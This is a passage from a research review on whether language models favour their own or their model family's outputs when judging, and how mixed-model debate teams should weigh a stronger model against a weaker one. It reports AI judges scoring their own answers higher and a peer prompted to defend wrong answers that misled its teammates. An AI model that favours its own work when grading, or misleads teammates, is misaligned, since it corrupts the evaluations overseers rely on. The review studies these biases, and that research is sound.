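Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7b-chat summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. They then showed each model its own summary paired with one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which the model had written. They showed each pair in both orders because swapping the summaries often reversed the model's preference, in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2.

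Without special training, GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the two stronger models. The study had no human ratings of quality, but the models' choices still showed self-preference. If two models judged only quality and agreed about it, the rates at which each chose its own summary over the other's would add up to 100%, but the sum was higher for every pair of models.

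Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to pick out their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, in a nearly linear relationship. Copies trained on unrelated properties, such as length, vowel count or readability, followed the same relationship. This doesn't show that recognition and preference are causally linked, because a growing tendency to pick familiar-looking text in answer to any question would produce the same pattern.

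One test gave some support for the idea that models favour their own writing because they recognise it. When the source labels were swapped, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary that the prompt falsely credited to them, but only on one of the two collections. Llama 2 showed no clear effect on either.

### Later tests of self-recognition

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found almost no self-recognition in ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, then read all the models' texts and answered whether it had written each one. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. When asked to pick the author from a list of all ten models, they were right 10.3% and 10.9% of the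 time at the two lengths, about the same as guessing. On the long texts, they picked a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, although those models had written 40% of the texts.

The conflict with the 2024 result is smaller than it seems, because Bai's models saw one text at a time and had nothing to compare it with. Panickssery and colleagues had also found recognition much weaker in that format. Only GPT-4 could distinguish authors there at all, and it rarely claimed any text as its own. GPT-5's written reasoning for answering "no" in Bai's test was similarly cautious, saying that it should not claim authorship without being certain.

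When asked which text they wrote, models may also pick the one they like best, whatever its origin. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models did this. Bai's models similarly tended to associate good writing with GPT and Claude in their reasoning. A study that asks both "which is better?" and "which is yours?" could therefore find a strong link between preference and recognition even if the models did not recognise their own text. Results also vary with the prompt and the training. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct recognised its own text across several tasks, while the version not trained to follow instructions did poorly.

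*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models recognise their own text without asking them. It tracked entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Five models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers, even when all five had instructions to write like pirates. The difference was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion. Models could also state whether someone else had written part of their reply, but a different internal process produced those statements. A model may therefore respond differently to its own text without being able to name its author. A receiver in a debate isn't asked who wrote an argument, so this unstated recognition is more likely than the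 stated kind to affect its answer.

### How much current models favour their own answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. The same eight then ranked all the answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the study compares two ranks:

rank bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the answer's author)

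A positive value means that the author ranked its own answer closer to first place than the others did. All eight models had a positive bias, averaging 1.22 places out of a possible seven.

| Judge | Average rank of its answers (1 = best) | Rivals it ranked below its own answer | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | 0.73 |
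| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | 0.32 |

Counting wins alone would make Opus 5 look the most biased, but the other judges also ranked its answers first on average. The two Qwen models would look less biased because their answers were weak and rarely won, although both ranked their own answers higher than other judges did.

Judges also favoured their relatives. Each family had two models in the study, and judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That figure mixes a judge's own answer with its sibling's, and Ansari and colleagues consider the two effects inseparable in their analysis. But the 1.22 counts the sibling among the seven other judges while the 1.27 does not, so the two averages can be solved together if every pairing has equal weight:

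bias for own answer − (bias for sibling's answer ÷ 7) = 1.22

(bias for own answer + bias for sibling's answer) ÷ 2 = 1.27

Compared with unrelated judges, a model ranks its own answer about 1.4 places higher and its sibling's about 1.2 places higher. This suggests that most of the apparent self-preference here is a preference for the model's family.

Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers did not remove the bias. On 200 of the questions, the average bias was 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them. The judges were evidently responding to something in the text, such as its style or its medical opinions. A model that recommends a treatment will also rate other answers higher for recommending it, which reflects a shared view rather than favouritism. The study had no doctors' ratings of the answers, so it cannot show which judges were right about quality.

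Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, removed matters of opinion by using criteria that a program can check. Twelve judges decided whether texts obeyed instructions such as "no commas" and whether code would pass particular tests. The measure is a ratio:

self-preference ratio = (rate at which a judge passes its own failures) ÷ (rate at which it passes unrelated models' failures)

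On code, eight of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1. Most of these ranged from 1.2 to 2.2, but GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, right on 97% of the tests, so it seldom passed unrelated models' failures. Dividing by such a small rate gives a very large ratio. On the written instructions, eleven judges had ratios above 1, but only two were statistically significant. The bias was much larger when judges chose between two texts than when they checked each criterion separately. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

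Even with objective criteria, part of the ratio may come from shared mistakes. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem, it may write faulty code and later approve it because it misreads the problem again. Pombal and colleagues did not test whether judges were equally lenient toward other models' code with the same fault.

### Preference for the family

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, isolated family preference by never letting a judge rate its own text. Models from four families compared pairs of responses to 194 prompts, each pair in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements. The study fixes the family that wrote the response and changes the judge:

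family lift = (support from the judge of the same family) − (average support from the other three judges)

Support is the share of comparisons won, with a tie counting as half a win. The last column shows the more obvious measure, how much more a judge supports its own family than other families.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Family lift | Own family minus other families, same judge |
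|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |

Qwen and Yi have the same lift after controlling for response quality. Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi impartial by the obvious measure because Qwen wrote the best responses and Yi the worst. The effect also persisted when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human ratings on a subset of the pairs. The judges changed 55.4% of their choices when the responses swapped places. Those pairs counted as ties, so some real preference may not appear in the table.

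A judge assigned roughly twice the probability per token to text from its own family. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this familiarity, the family effect fell by 61%. The higher probability resembles the lower entropy that Asvin G. and Lindsey found when models read their own text. The drop doesn't establish that familiarity causes the family effect, because a judge may find good text easier to predict.

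Other studies give mixed results, though none aimed mainly to measure family preference in a debate. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT judges scored models from their own families higher, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a lift of 3.80 points for Gemma and 2.63 for Llama, but −2.78 for Qwen. In *Re-Search* (2026), each of three judges rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points above the other judges' average, but the Qwen judge still ranked its own family last.

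*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) finds no consistent family advantage with GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1 as judges. GPT-5.4 scored its own model's descriptions 0.10 lower than Gemini did, but it also scored Claude's 0.09 lower. The sign and size of family preference therefore depend on the judge and the task, and a positive result for one family is weak evidence of a preference in another.

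### Shared mistakes

A judge that makes the same mistakes as a debater cannot catch them, even if it has no preference for that debater. A second judge from the same family may then add little. Awuni and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues, who found that judges favour models that behave like themselves, and Kohli's 2026 study *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By the formula for effective voters that Batra and colleagues used for three copies, nine judges count as two independent ones if the correlation between their errors is about 0.44.

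The mathematics experiments by Nilayam and colleagues allow a direct comparison between a related and an unrelated peer. Qwen-2.5-7B began with a wrong answer in about 41% of cases. Its larger relative, Qwen-2.5-72B, was also wrong in about 72% of those cases, compared with about 60% for Gemma-3-12B. The two peers were almost equally accurate overall, at about 66% and 68%, so the related peer's errors overlapped more with Qwen-2.5-7B's. These figures don't show whether the models gave the same wrong answers.

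Models from the same developer don't always share more errors. When two copies of GPT-4.1 worked with GPT-OSS-120B, which is also from OpenAI, there were 12.8% of problems on which every member was initially wrong. The figure was the same when they worked with Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. If the models' errors had been independent, it would have been about 5% for both teams, even counting the two GPT-4.1 copies as one model, so some problems were probably hard for all of them. Because any two models will share many failures, a same-family pair has to be compared with an unrelated pair on the same questions.

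### One's own answer against a peer's

Debate adds another source of bias, because the prompt usually tells a model which answer is its own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured what models do with that information. Five copies of one model answered a question, and each then saw its own answer and one peer's. For cases in which the two answers differed, the study defines two rates:

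conformity = share of cases in which the model adopts the peer's answer

obstinacy = share of cases in which the model repeats its own

The peers are copies, so neither answer should be better on average, and a model that looked only at content would have about the same rate for both. Choi and colleagues therefore ran the debates again without saying whose answer was whose. Their measure of identity bias is the change in the gap between the two rates:

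identity bias = (conformity − obstinacy, with labels) − (conformity − obstinacy, without labels)

A positive value means the labels push a model toward its peer's answer, and a negative value means they push it toward its own. The value was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four question sets. Both exceptions came from Mistral-7B.

| Model and questions | Conformity, with labels | Obstinacy, with labels | Gap with labels | Gap without labels |
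|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medicine | 80.0% | 19.2% | +60.8 points | +2.4 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | 61.8% | 38.2% | +23.6 points | +3.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 54.3% | 39.2% | +15.1 points | −15.7 points |
| Mistral-7B, grade-school arithmetic | 23.3% | 53.5% | −30.2 points | −15.7 points |

Removing the labels generally reduced harmful changes more than helpful ones. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, right copies adopted a wrong peer's answer 64.3% less often, while wrong copies adopted a right peer's answer 14.9% less often. The step-by-step and reflection prompts that Qu and colleagues tried cut both kinds of change by similar amounts. In one medical case, a copy with labels worked out the right diagnosis again but then switched to its peer's wrong answer because the peer had suggested it. Without labels, the copy kept the right diagnosis.

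The labels may not account for the whole effect. In the labelled prompt, the model's own answer always came first and its peer's last, while the unlabelled prompt shuffled them. Zhang and colleagues found that later answers carry more weight in this kind of debate, so the model could be deferring to its peer partly because the peer's answer came last. Shuffling the answers while keeping the labels would separate the effect of the labels from that of position.

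The experiment compares how a model treats its own answers and a peer's, but not how it treats answers from different model families. Its mixed teams were copies of one model with different roles, such as doctor or programmer, so the text of both answers in a pair was about equally familiar. In a team of different models, removing the labels would not remove differences in style, and Ansari's judges favoured their own answers even without names. A test of family preference would show a model two unlabelled arguments for the same answer, one from its own family and one from another.

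This also helps explain why models favour their own text as judges but often follow their peers in debate. Ansari's judges compared their own writing with that of seven other models. Choi's debaters read an answer from a copy of themselves, labelled as another agent's opinion, and were told to consider it and update their own.

### Related peers in debate

Nilayam and colleagues come closest to testing family preference in a debate. Two copies of Qwen-2.5-7B worked with either a larger Qwen or a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems:

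| | Qwen-2.5-72B as peer | Gemma-3-12B as peer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 7.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Reception | 52.2% | 62.2% |
| 95% interval for reception | 38.5% to 65.8% | 50.0% to 73.7% |
| Gain after the first exchange | 3.4 points | 7.9 points |

If receivers favoured their own family, reception should be higher with the Qwen peer. It was 10 points lower, but the intervals overlap too much to show a preference in either direction. With only 180 cases for the Qwen peer, the data can't rule out a modest preference either.

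The smaller gain with the related peer came mostly from overlapping errors. Qwen-2.5-72B was the only one of the pair to be right in about 11.5% of cases, compared with 16.5% for Gemma, so it could correct fewer errors. Multiplying these shares by reception gives about 6.0 points of corrections from Qwen and 10.3 from Gemma. If reception had been 62.2% with both peers, about three quarters of this difference would remain.

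On MuSiQue, a Gemma-3-12B peer instructed to defend wrong answers raised the corruption rate of its two Gemma teammates by 8.47 points in the first exchange, while a Qwen-2.5-7B peer with the same instruction raised it by 2.66 points. The Gemma peer was an exact copy of its teammates and the Qwen peer was weaker than they were, so greater ability, familiar text and family membership could each explain the difference. An unrelated peer can also do considerable harm when it is stronger, as GPT-OSS did to Llama-3.1-70B on the mathematics problems. Separating these explanations would require testing an unrelated misleading peer as accurate as Gemma, and a weaker one from Gemma's own family.

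## Warranted deference: what a mixed team should do when its persuasive member may be wrong

Warranted deference means adopting a peer's answer only as far as evidence of the peer's accuracy supports it. A peer's model family and the familiarity of its writing do not show whether the peer is right, so a receiver needs other evidence before giving up its own answer. A persuasive argument counts as evidence only if models make arguments like it more often when they are right than when they are wrong.

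### The threshold for overturning the stronger model

In the illustration with 100 questions, the two models disagree on 44, and the stronger one is right on 32 of those. A team with no other information should take the stronger model's answer every time, even if the weaker one argues better. The team then scores 80 and misses the 12 questions that only the weaker model gets right.

Suppose the team can also observe some signal, such as an arithmetic slip in the stronger model's solution, and switches to the weaker model's answer whenever the signal appears. Switching helps on the 12 questions and hurts on the 32:

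change in score = 12 × (how often the signal appears when the weaker model is right) − 32 × (how often it appears when the stronger model is right)

The change is positive only if the signal is more than 32 ÷ 12 = 2.67 times likelier when the weaker model is right than when the stronger one is. With made-up signals, the scores are:

| Rule | Right answers gained | Right answers lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
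| Always follow the stronger model | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Toss a coin in every disagreement | 6 | 16 | 70 |
| Switch on a signal that appears in 60% of the 12 and 30% of the 32 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 77.6 |
| Switch on a signal that appears in 50% of the 12 and 10% of the 32 | 6 | 3.2 | 82.8 |
| Always choose correctly | 12 | 0 | 92 |

A signal that is twice as common when the weaker model is right sounds useful, but acting on it costs this team 2.4 points. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, derives the same condition for any two models whose votes a team combines:

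required ratio = 1 + capability gap ÷ share of questions that only the weaker model gets right

The threshold differs greatly between real pairs. Nilayam and colleagues' counts on hard mathematics problems put it at about 1.4 when GPT-4.1 contradicts Gemini-2.5-Flash and about 19 when Llama-3.1-70B contradicts GPT-OSS-120B. A hint just strong enough to justify listening to GPT-4.1 would be far too weak to justify listening to Llama. Ali also shows that, for a given average accuracy, each extra point in the accuracy gap between two models takes half a point off the most that even a perfect chooser could add.

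### Signals that can pass the threshold

Checkable work is the most promising source of a strong signal, because a receiver can repeat a calculation or run a program without trusting its author. Two methods for overturning a majority vote show how much the kind of check matters. On grade-school arithmetic, an auditor that compared solutions where they diverged recovered correct minority answers at 24 times the rate at which it lost correct majority answers. For GPT-4o, which judged whole debates, the ratio was 2.2. The auditor's ratio would be more than high enough in the illustration, but GPT-4o's would be too low. Neither test set a weaker model against a stronger one, so the ratios could differ in a mixed team.

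Confidence can also be useful evidence if it is calibrated, meaning that a model that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Suppose two calibrated models with independent errors disagree on a two-option question. If the weaker one is 95% sure and the stronger one is 70% sure, the odds that the weaker one is right are about 8 to 1. But the models in Vamosi's debates were about as confident when wrong as when right, so their stated confidence had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and gave little evidence of which model was right.

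How often a model repeats its answer may be more informative than what it reports about itself. Ali had ten open-weight models of 20 to 31 billion parameters answer every question 24 times. One test had 98 digital forensics questions, which the models investigated with software tools. Qwen3.6-27B's most frequent answer was right on 31.1% of them and Gemma-4-31B's on 22.4%, so the required ratio was 4.4. When each of Gemma's votes counted for two thirds of one of Qwen's, accuracy fell to 30.6%. When each counted for between a twelfth and a sixth, accuracy rose to 32.7%, because Gemma's votes then affected the result only where Qwen's own answers were tied. The gain came from two questions, so it illustrates consulting the weaker model when the stronger one is undecided but does not establish that this works.

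A measured record of accuracy supplies the starting odds. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives the proof that, when errors are independent, the best vote weighs each model by the logarithm of its odds of being right:

weight = log(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

Accuracies of 80% and 60% correspond to odds of 4 and 1.5, so the stronger model in the illustration gets a log-odds weight of 1.39 and the weaker one 0.41. Three weaker models that agree cannot outweigh the stronger one, but four can. An equal vote between the stronger model and two independent weaker ones would be right only 74.4% of the time. Even with four independent weaker models, the weighted vote reaches just 80.5%, half a point above the stronger model alone. Copies of one model share many errors, so agreement among four copies would be weaker evidence than agreement among four independent models.

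Weighting votes helps most when the voters differ in accuracy. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves that, for independent voters slightly better than chance, the advantage of weighted over equal votes grows with the variance of the voters' accuracies. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports an average gain over equal voting of 4.4 points in the 7 test settings where voters differed most in accuracy, and 1.1 points in the other 53. These gains are optimistic because the weights came from the same questions used to measure them.

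In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), a plain majority vote among seven different models was less accurate than the best model alone, scoring 92.27% against 93.50% on MMLU and 84.22% against 87.97% on MMLU-Pro. Cooke's method, which originated in work with human experts and weights each one by its performance on test questions, beat the best model on MMLU. On both benchmarks, it did better overall than the other ways of combining the answers.

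The team has to measure the record itself. A claimed record influences models whether or not it is true. Shapira's models, for example, adopted wrong answers from sources that were reported to have been accurate in the past. Batra and colleagues cite other research in which capable peers, or users a model takes for experts, override its correct reasoning.

Length and fluency fail the test because they mostly reflect which model is writing. Qwen3 generally wrote longer replies than DeepSeek-R1, but that difference doesn't show which model is right about a given question. If the weaker model writes the longer argument in half of the 12 cases where it is right and half of the 32 where it is wrong, a team that follows the longer argument scores 70, the same as with a coin toss. Persistence has a similar defect. Wu and colleagues found that models in a minority more readily kept a right answer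 than corrected a wrong one, which they read as a bias toward the first answer. A model may therefore hold out only because of that bias.

### Calling the stronger model alone

The simplest way to defer to the stronger model is to skip the discussion. In the comparison by Nilayam and colleagues, debate used a median of 62 times as many tokens as one call to the stronger model and seldom beat it. They did not test how well the stronger model would do if it used a similar number of tokens to answer many times.

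In Ali's data on 3,000 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, Gemma-4-31B was right 66.1% of the time with one answer and 69.0% with the most frequent of 24. Magistral-Small, the least accurate of the ten models when each gave one answer, improved from 36.5% to 47.4%. A fair comparison with debate therefore needs to include repeated answers, although these models and questions differ from those Nilayam and colleagues used.

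A team that calls only the stronger model loses every right answer that only the weaker one has. There are few such answers when GPT-OSS-120B is paired with Llama-3.1-70B, so a second model is hard to justify. There are more when Gemini-2.5-Flash is paired with GPT-4.1, but the team still needs a way to identify them.

Xu and colleagues got a better result for debate on multiple-choice questions, where their mixed teams beat a single answer from the stronger model, perhaps partly because the teams had more attempts. Comparing debate with repeated answers from the stronger model, using equal compute and both multiple-choice and open questions, would help settle which result is typical.

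### Voting without discussion

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies of a model with a majority vote on the copies' first answers. Across seven benchmarks, the vote averaged 76.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 73.8% for the best of nine debate formats and 72.1% for a single copy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. Nearly all of the vote's lead for Qwen came from one set of arithmetic problems, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both scored about 73%, but the vote was still the better choice because it didn't require the extra computation of a discussion.

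Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each debater holds a stock of votes for every option and adds one for each peer's answer it reads. Some debaters drift toward the right answer and others away from it, but the expected share of belief in the right answer doesn't change. In a mixed team whose members start equally firm, the stronger and weaker models move toward each other under the same rule, and their average doesn't change. In the illustration, both would drift toward 70%, so the stronger model would lose as much as the weaker one gained. Real debaters can do better if they adopt right answers more readily than wrong ones, as the receivers of Nilayam and colleagues did.

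To see how much such a bias could help, Choi and colleagues had every copy keep the right answer once it had given it, which requires the answer key. Qwen's average after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. Two rules that need no answer key had copies keep or adopt the majority's answer, and brought the average after two rounds to about 76%, just under the plain vote.

Most of these teams consisted of identical copies of one model. In one test, Choi and colleagues gave the copies different roles, such as mathematician and lawyer, but all of them were Qwen2.5-7B. In a vote among unequal models, weaker members can also outvote the stronger one when it is right, as GPT-5's teammates did on Humanity's Last Exam.

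Ali tested unequal votes on all 45 pairs of the ten models, giving the weaker model 40% of the vote. On SuperGPQA, 20 pairs beat their stronger member, by at most 2.7 points. Only 11 pairs did on GPQA's hardest questions, and only 7 on the forensic tasks, where the average pair lost 3.5 points. Fitting the weights to known answers helped a little. When Ali set each pair's weight using 40% of the SuperGPQA questions and tested it on the rest, the average pair gained 0.51 points, whereas equal votes lost 0.77. On the forensic tasks, no weight that Ali tried beat the stronger model alone for 35 of the 45 pairs.

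### Selecting an answer or a model

A selector reads the finished answers and keeps one. In the illustration, a selector that decides every disagreement must choose the right side in more than 32 of the 44, or 73%, to beat the stronger model. A selector that is right in 70% of them would bring the team to 78.8, below the stronger model's score.

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, express the same requirement as a minimum quality for the selector, on a scale where 0 is a random pick and 1 is always choosing the best answer:

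minimum quality = (best model − team average) ÷ (perfect choice − team average)

For the illustration this is (80 − 70) ÷ (92 − 70) = 0.45. If the selector is worse than that, mixing models does harm, and if it is better, mixing helps. Their experiment used 42 open-ended tasks in coding, fiction, ethics, science and other fields. Three models each wrote a response, and the team's output then competed with a single response from Claude Opus. A win rate of 50% means parity with that response. Because the three judges that selected the winners also scored them, the study includes a second scoring by independent judges:

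| Team | How the team settled | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges select | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges select | 92.9% | 72.6% |
| Three copies of Claude Opus | Judges select | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Members vote for the best response | 49.6% | 50.6% |
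| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet merges the responses | 17.9% | 31.2% |

Independent scoring reduced the advantage of selection by more than half but did not remove it. Merging the responses did worst under both sets of judges, which is consistent with how compromise hurt Pappu's teams. The surprising result in the second row comes from an unplanned comparison. The researchers suggest that a weaker response makes the best one easier to recognise, but the team with Haiku also lacked GPT-5.4, so the result may instead reflect how the judges rated GPT-5.4's responses.

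Judges can approve a wrong answer. If the stronger model writes a convincing one, a selector that rewards polish will pick it, and the mistake would count as a success in the win rate.

Members can also vote with limited budgets. In quadratic voting, each additional vote for an option uses more of the budget than the last, so a voter who strongly backs one option has less left for the others. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports that a mixed team scored 82.5% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition with such a budget and 78.3% without it. The difference is little more than one of the competition's 30 problems, and each score comes from that version's best round.

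Routing picks a model before anyone answers, usually from features of the question. The same threshold applies. Suppose that 10 of the 44 disagreements concern law and the weaker model is right on 7 of these. Legal questions then make up 58% of the 12 disagreements where the weaker model is right and 9% of the 32 where the stronger model is right, a ratio of 6.2. Sending them to the weaker model raises the score from 80 to 84. In CoEval, the ranking of models differed by subject, which suggests that such patterns exist. But a router can't react to a mistake in a particular answer, so it errs whenever the model it favours for a subject gets a question on that subject wrong. Nilayam and colleagues didn't compare their debates with a trained router, so their evidence for calling one model directly doesn't show how well routing would work.

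### Making the stronger model less agreeable

Teams that keep the discussion can try to change how their members behave in it. Xu and colleagues wrote prompts based on agreeableness, a trait from personality psychology that covers how far someone accommodates other people's views. They tested these prompts in the order that disadvantages the stronger model, in which it speaks after both weaker copies:

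| Condition | Stronger model's influence | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No personality prompt | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Stronger model less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Stronger model less agreeable, weaker copies more | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| Weaker copies more agreeable | 62.6% | 66.4% |
| Weaker copies less agreeable | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| Stronger model more agreeable | 47.8% | 61.3% |

Prompting the stronger model to be less agreeable raised accuracy by 1.64 points. Letting it speak first, without that prompt, raised accuracy by 2.34 points. Xu and colleagues did not combine the two, so a team that already lets the stronger model speak first can't assume that the prompt will help.

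The prompt makes the stronger model hold its position whether it is right or wrong, much as reflection prompts do. When the weaker copies also became more agreeable, the stronger model gained another 3 points of influence and the team lost 0.9 points of accuracy, probably because the copies gave up some right answers. The prompt is therefore useful when a strong model yields too easily, but it is risky if that model already dominates. The team also has to know in advance which model is stronger.

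In a parallel test, prompts for high extraversion generally made models write longer justifications, but the prompted side did not consistently gain influence.

### Training models to resist and to accept

A prompt that only strengthens resistance can't improve a model's judgement, so some researchers have tried training. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) generated training data by having two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. The researchers collected several alternative replies at each turn, so every conversation branched like a tree. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternatives, using equal numbers of cases where the model should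 keep its answer and cases where it should yield.

They trained three versions of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B and tested them on conversations in which the model had to keep a right answer or give up a wrong one:

| Version of Llama-3.1-70B | Right when it should resist | Right when it should yield |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Trained only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Trained only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% |
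| Trained on both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

If these rates held for the stronger model in the illustration, the untrained version would gain about 7 of the 12 questions that only the weaker model gets right and lose about 15 of the 32, ending near 73. The version trained on both would gain about 8, lose about 6 and end near 82. Its ratio is 3.5, above the threshold of 2.67, while the untrained version's is 1.4. These gains, losses and scores are estimates calculated with rates from a different test.

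Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested a mixed team, pairing the 70B model with Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 trivia questions. Without training, the pair's accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the stronger model answered first. Xu's teams showed the opposite order effect. Both models first answered independently here, so the model that opened was also the first to read its partner's answer and reconsider. Training on both skills raised the pair's average accuracy over the two orders from 71.7% to 74.2%. When the trained model opened, it still finished 2.1 points below its accuracy alone.

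On common-sense questions that were not part of the training, the untrained pair scored 78.5% in the good order and 73.2% in the bad one. With the trained model, the two orders scored 77.7% and 78.5%. Training removed the disadvantage of the bad order but did not improve on the best untrained result, so it is most useful to a team that doesn't know which model should speak first.

A further analysis, on a trained 8B model, suggests that training taught it to compare how plausible the two answers were. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and its partner's correctly predicted, in about 96% of cases, whether the model would switch. How confident either message sounded added nothing significant to the prediction. The model could recognise some right answers that it had not produced itself, but comparing plausibility offers little protection against a mistake that both models find plausible.

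Later work uses reinforcement learning. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) describes a reward for both a correct final answer and reasoning that considers several perspectives. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) prepares reasoning models for debate by encouraging them to compare competing solutions and correct their errors. It also warns that more coherent debaters could overstate their confidence or amplify biased arguments. Team accuracy alone would not reveal that harm, so tests of such training should also measure how often the trained model wins the argument when it is wrong.

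### Long tasks without a checkable answer

Nearly all the evidence for these options comes from questions with short answers. Stengel-Eskin's tests used trivia and common-sense questions, and Xu and colleagues caution that their multiple-choice results may not carry over to writing, planning or coding. Ali's forensic tasks, in which models investigated disk images and network traffic over many steps, come closest to long practical work, but each still ended in a short answer that a grader could check. Ali also grouped all correct answers together while leaving wrong ones scattered, which makes voting look better than it would in practice, yet most pairs still failed to gain.

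There is no obvious way to vote when every member writes something different. When Choi and colleagues tried debate on news summaries, they reported the best member's score in each round because they could not take a majority of five texts. That score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, barely changed over three rounds. Selection worked on open-ended outputs in Maryanskyy's experiment, but that experiment covered only a single round of responses, with other models as judges. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, models debating matters of opinion kept their first choice more than nine times in ten, and there was no answer key to check whether they were right to do so.

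The threshold is hard to set for such work because a team can't count how often the weaker model is right in disagreements that nobody can settle. It can do so for the parts of a task that can be checked, such as whether code passes its tests or a quotation matches its source. But a model's record on those parts may not carry over to the rest, such as which design to choose or how to weigh conflicting evidence, and none of these studies measured whether it does.
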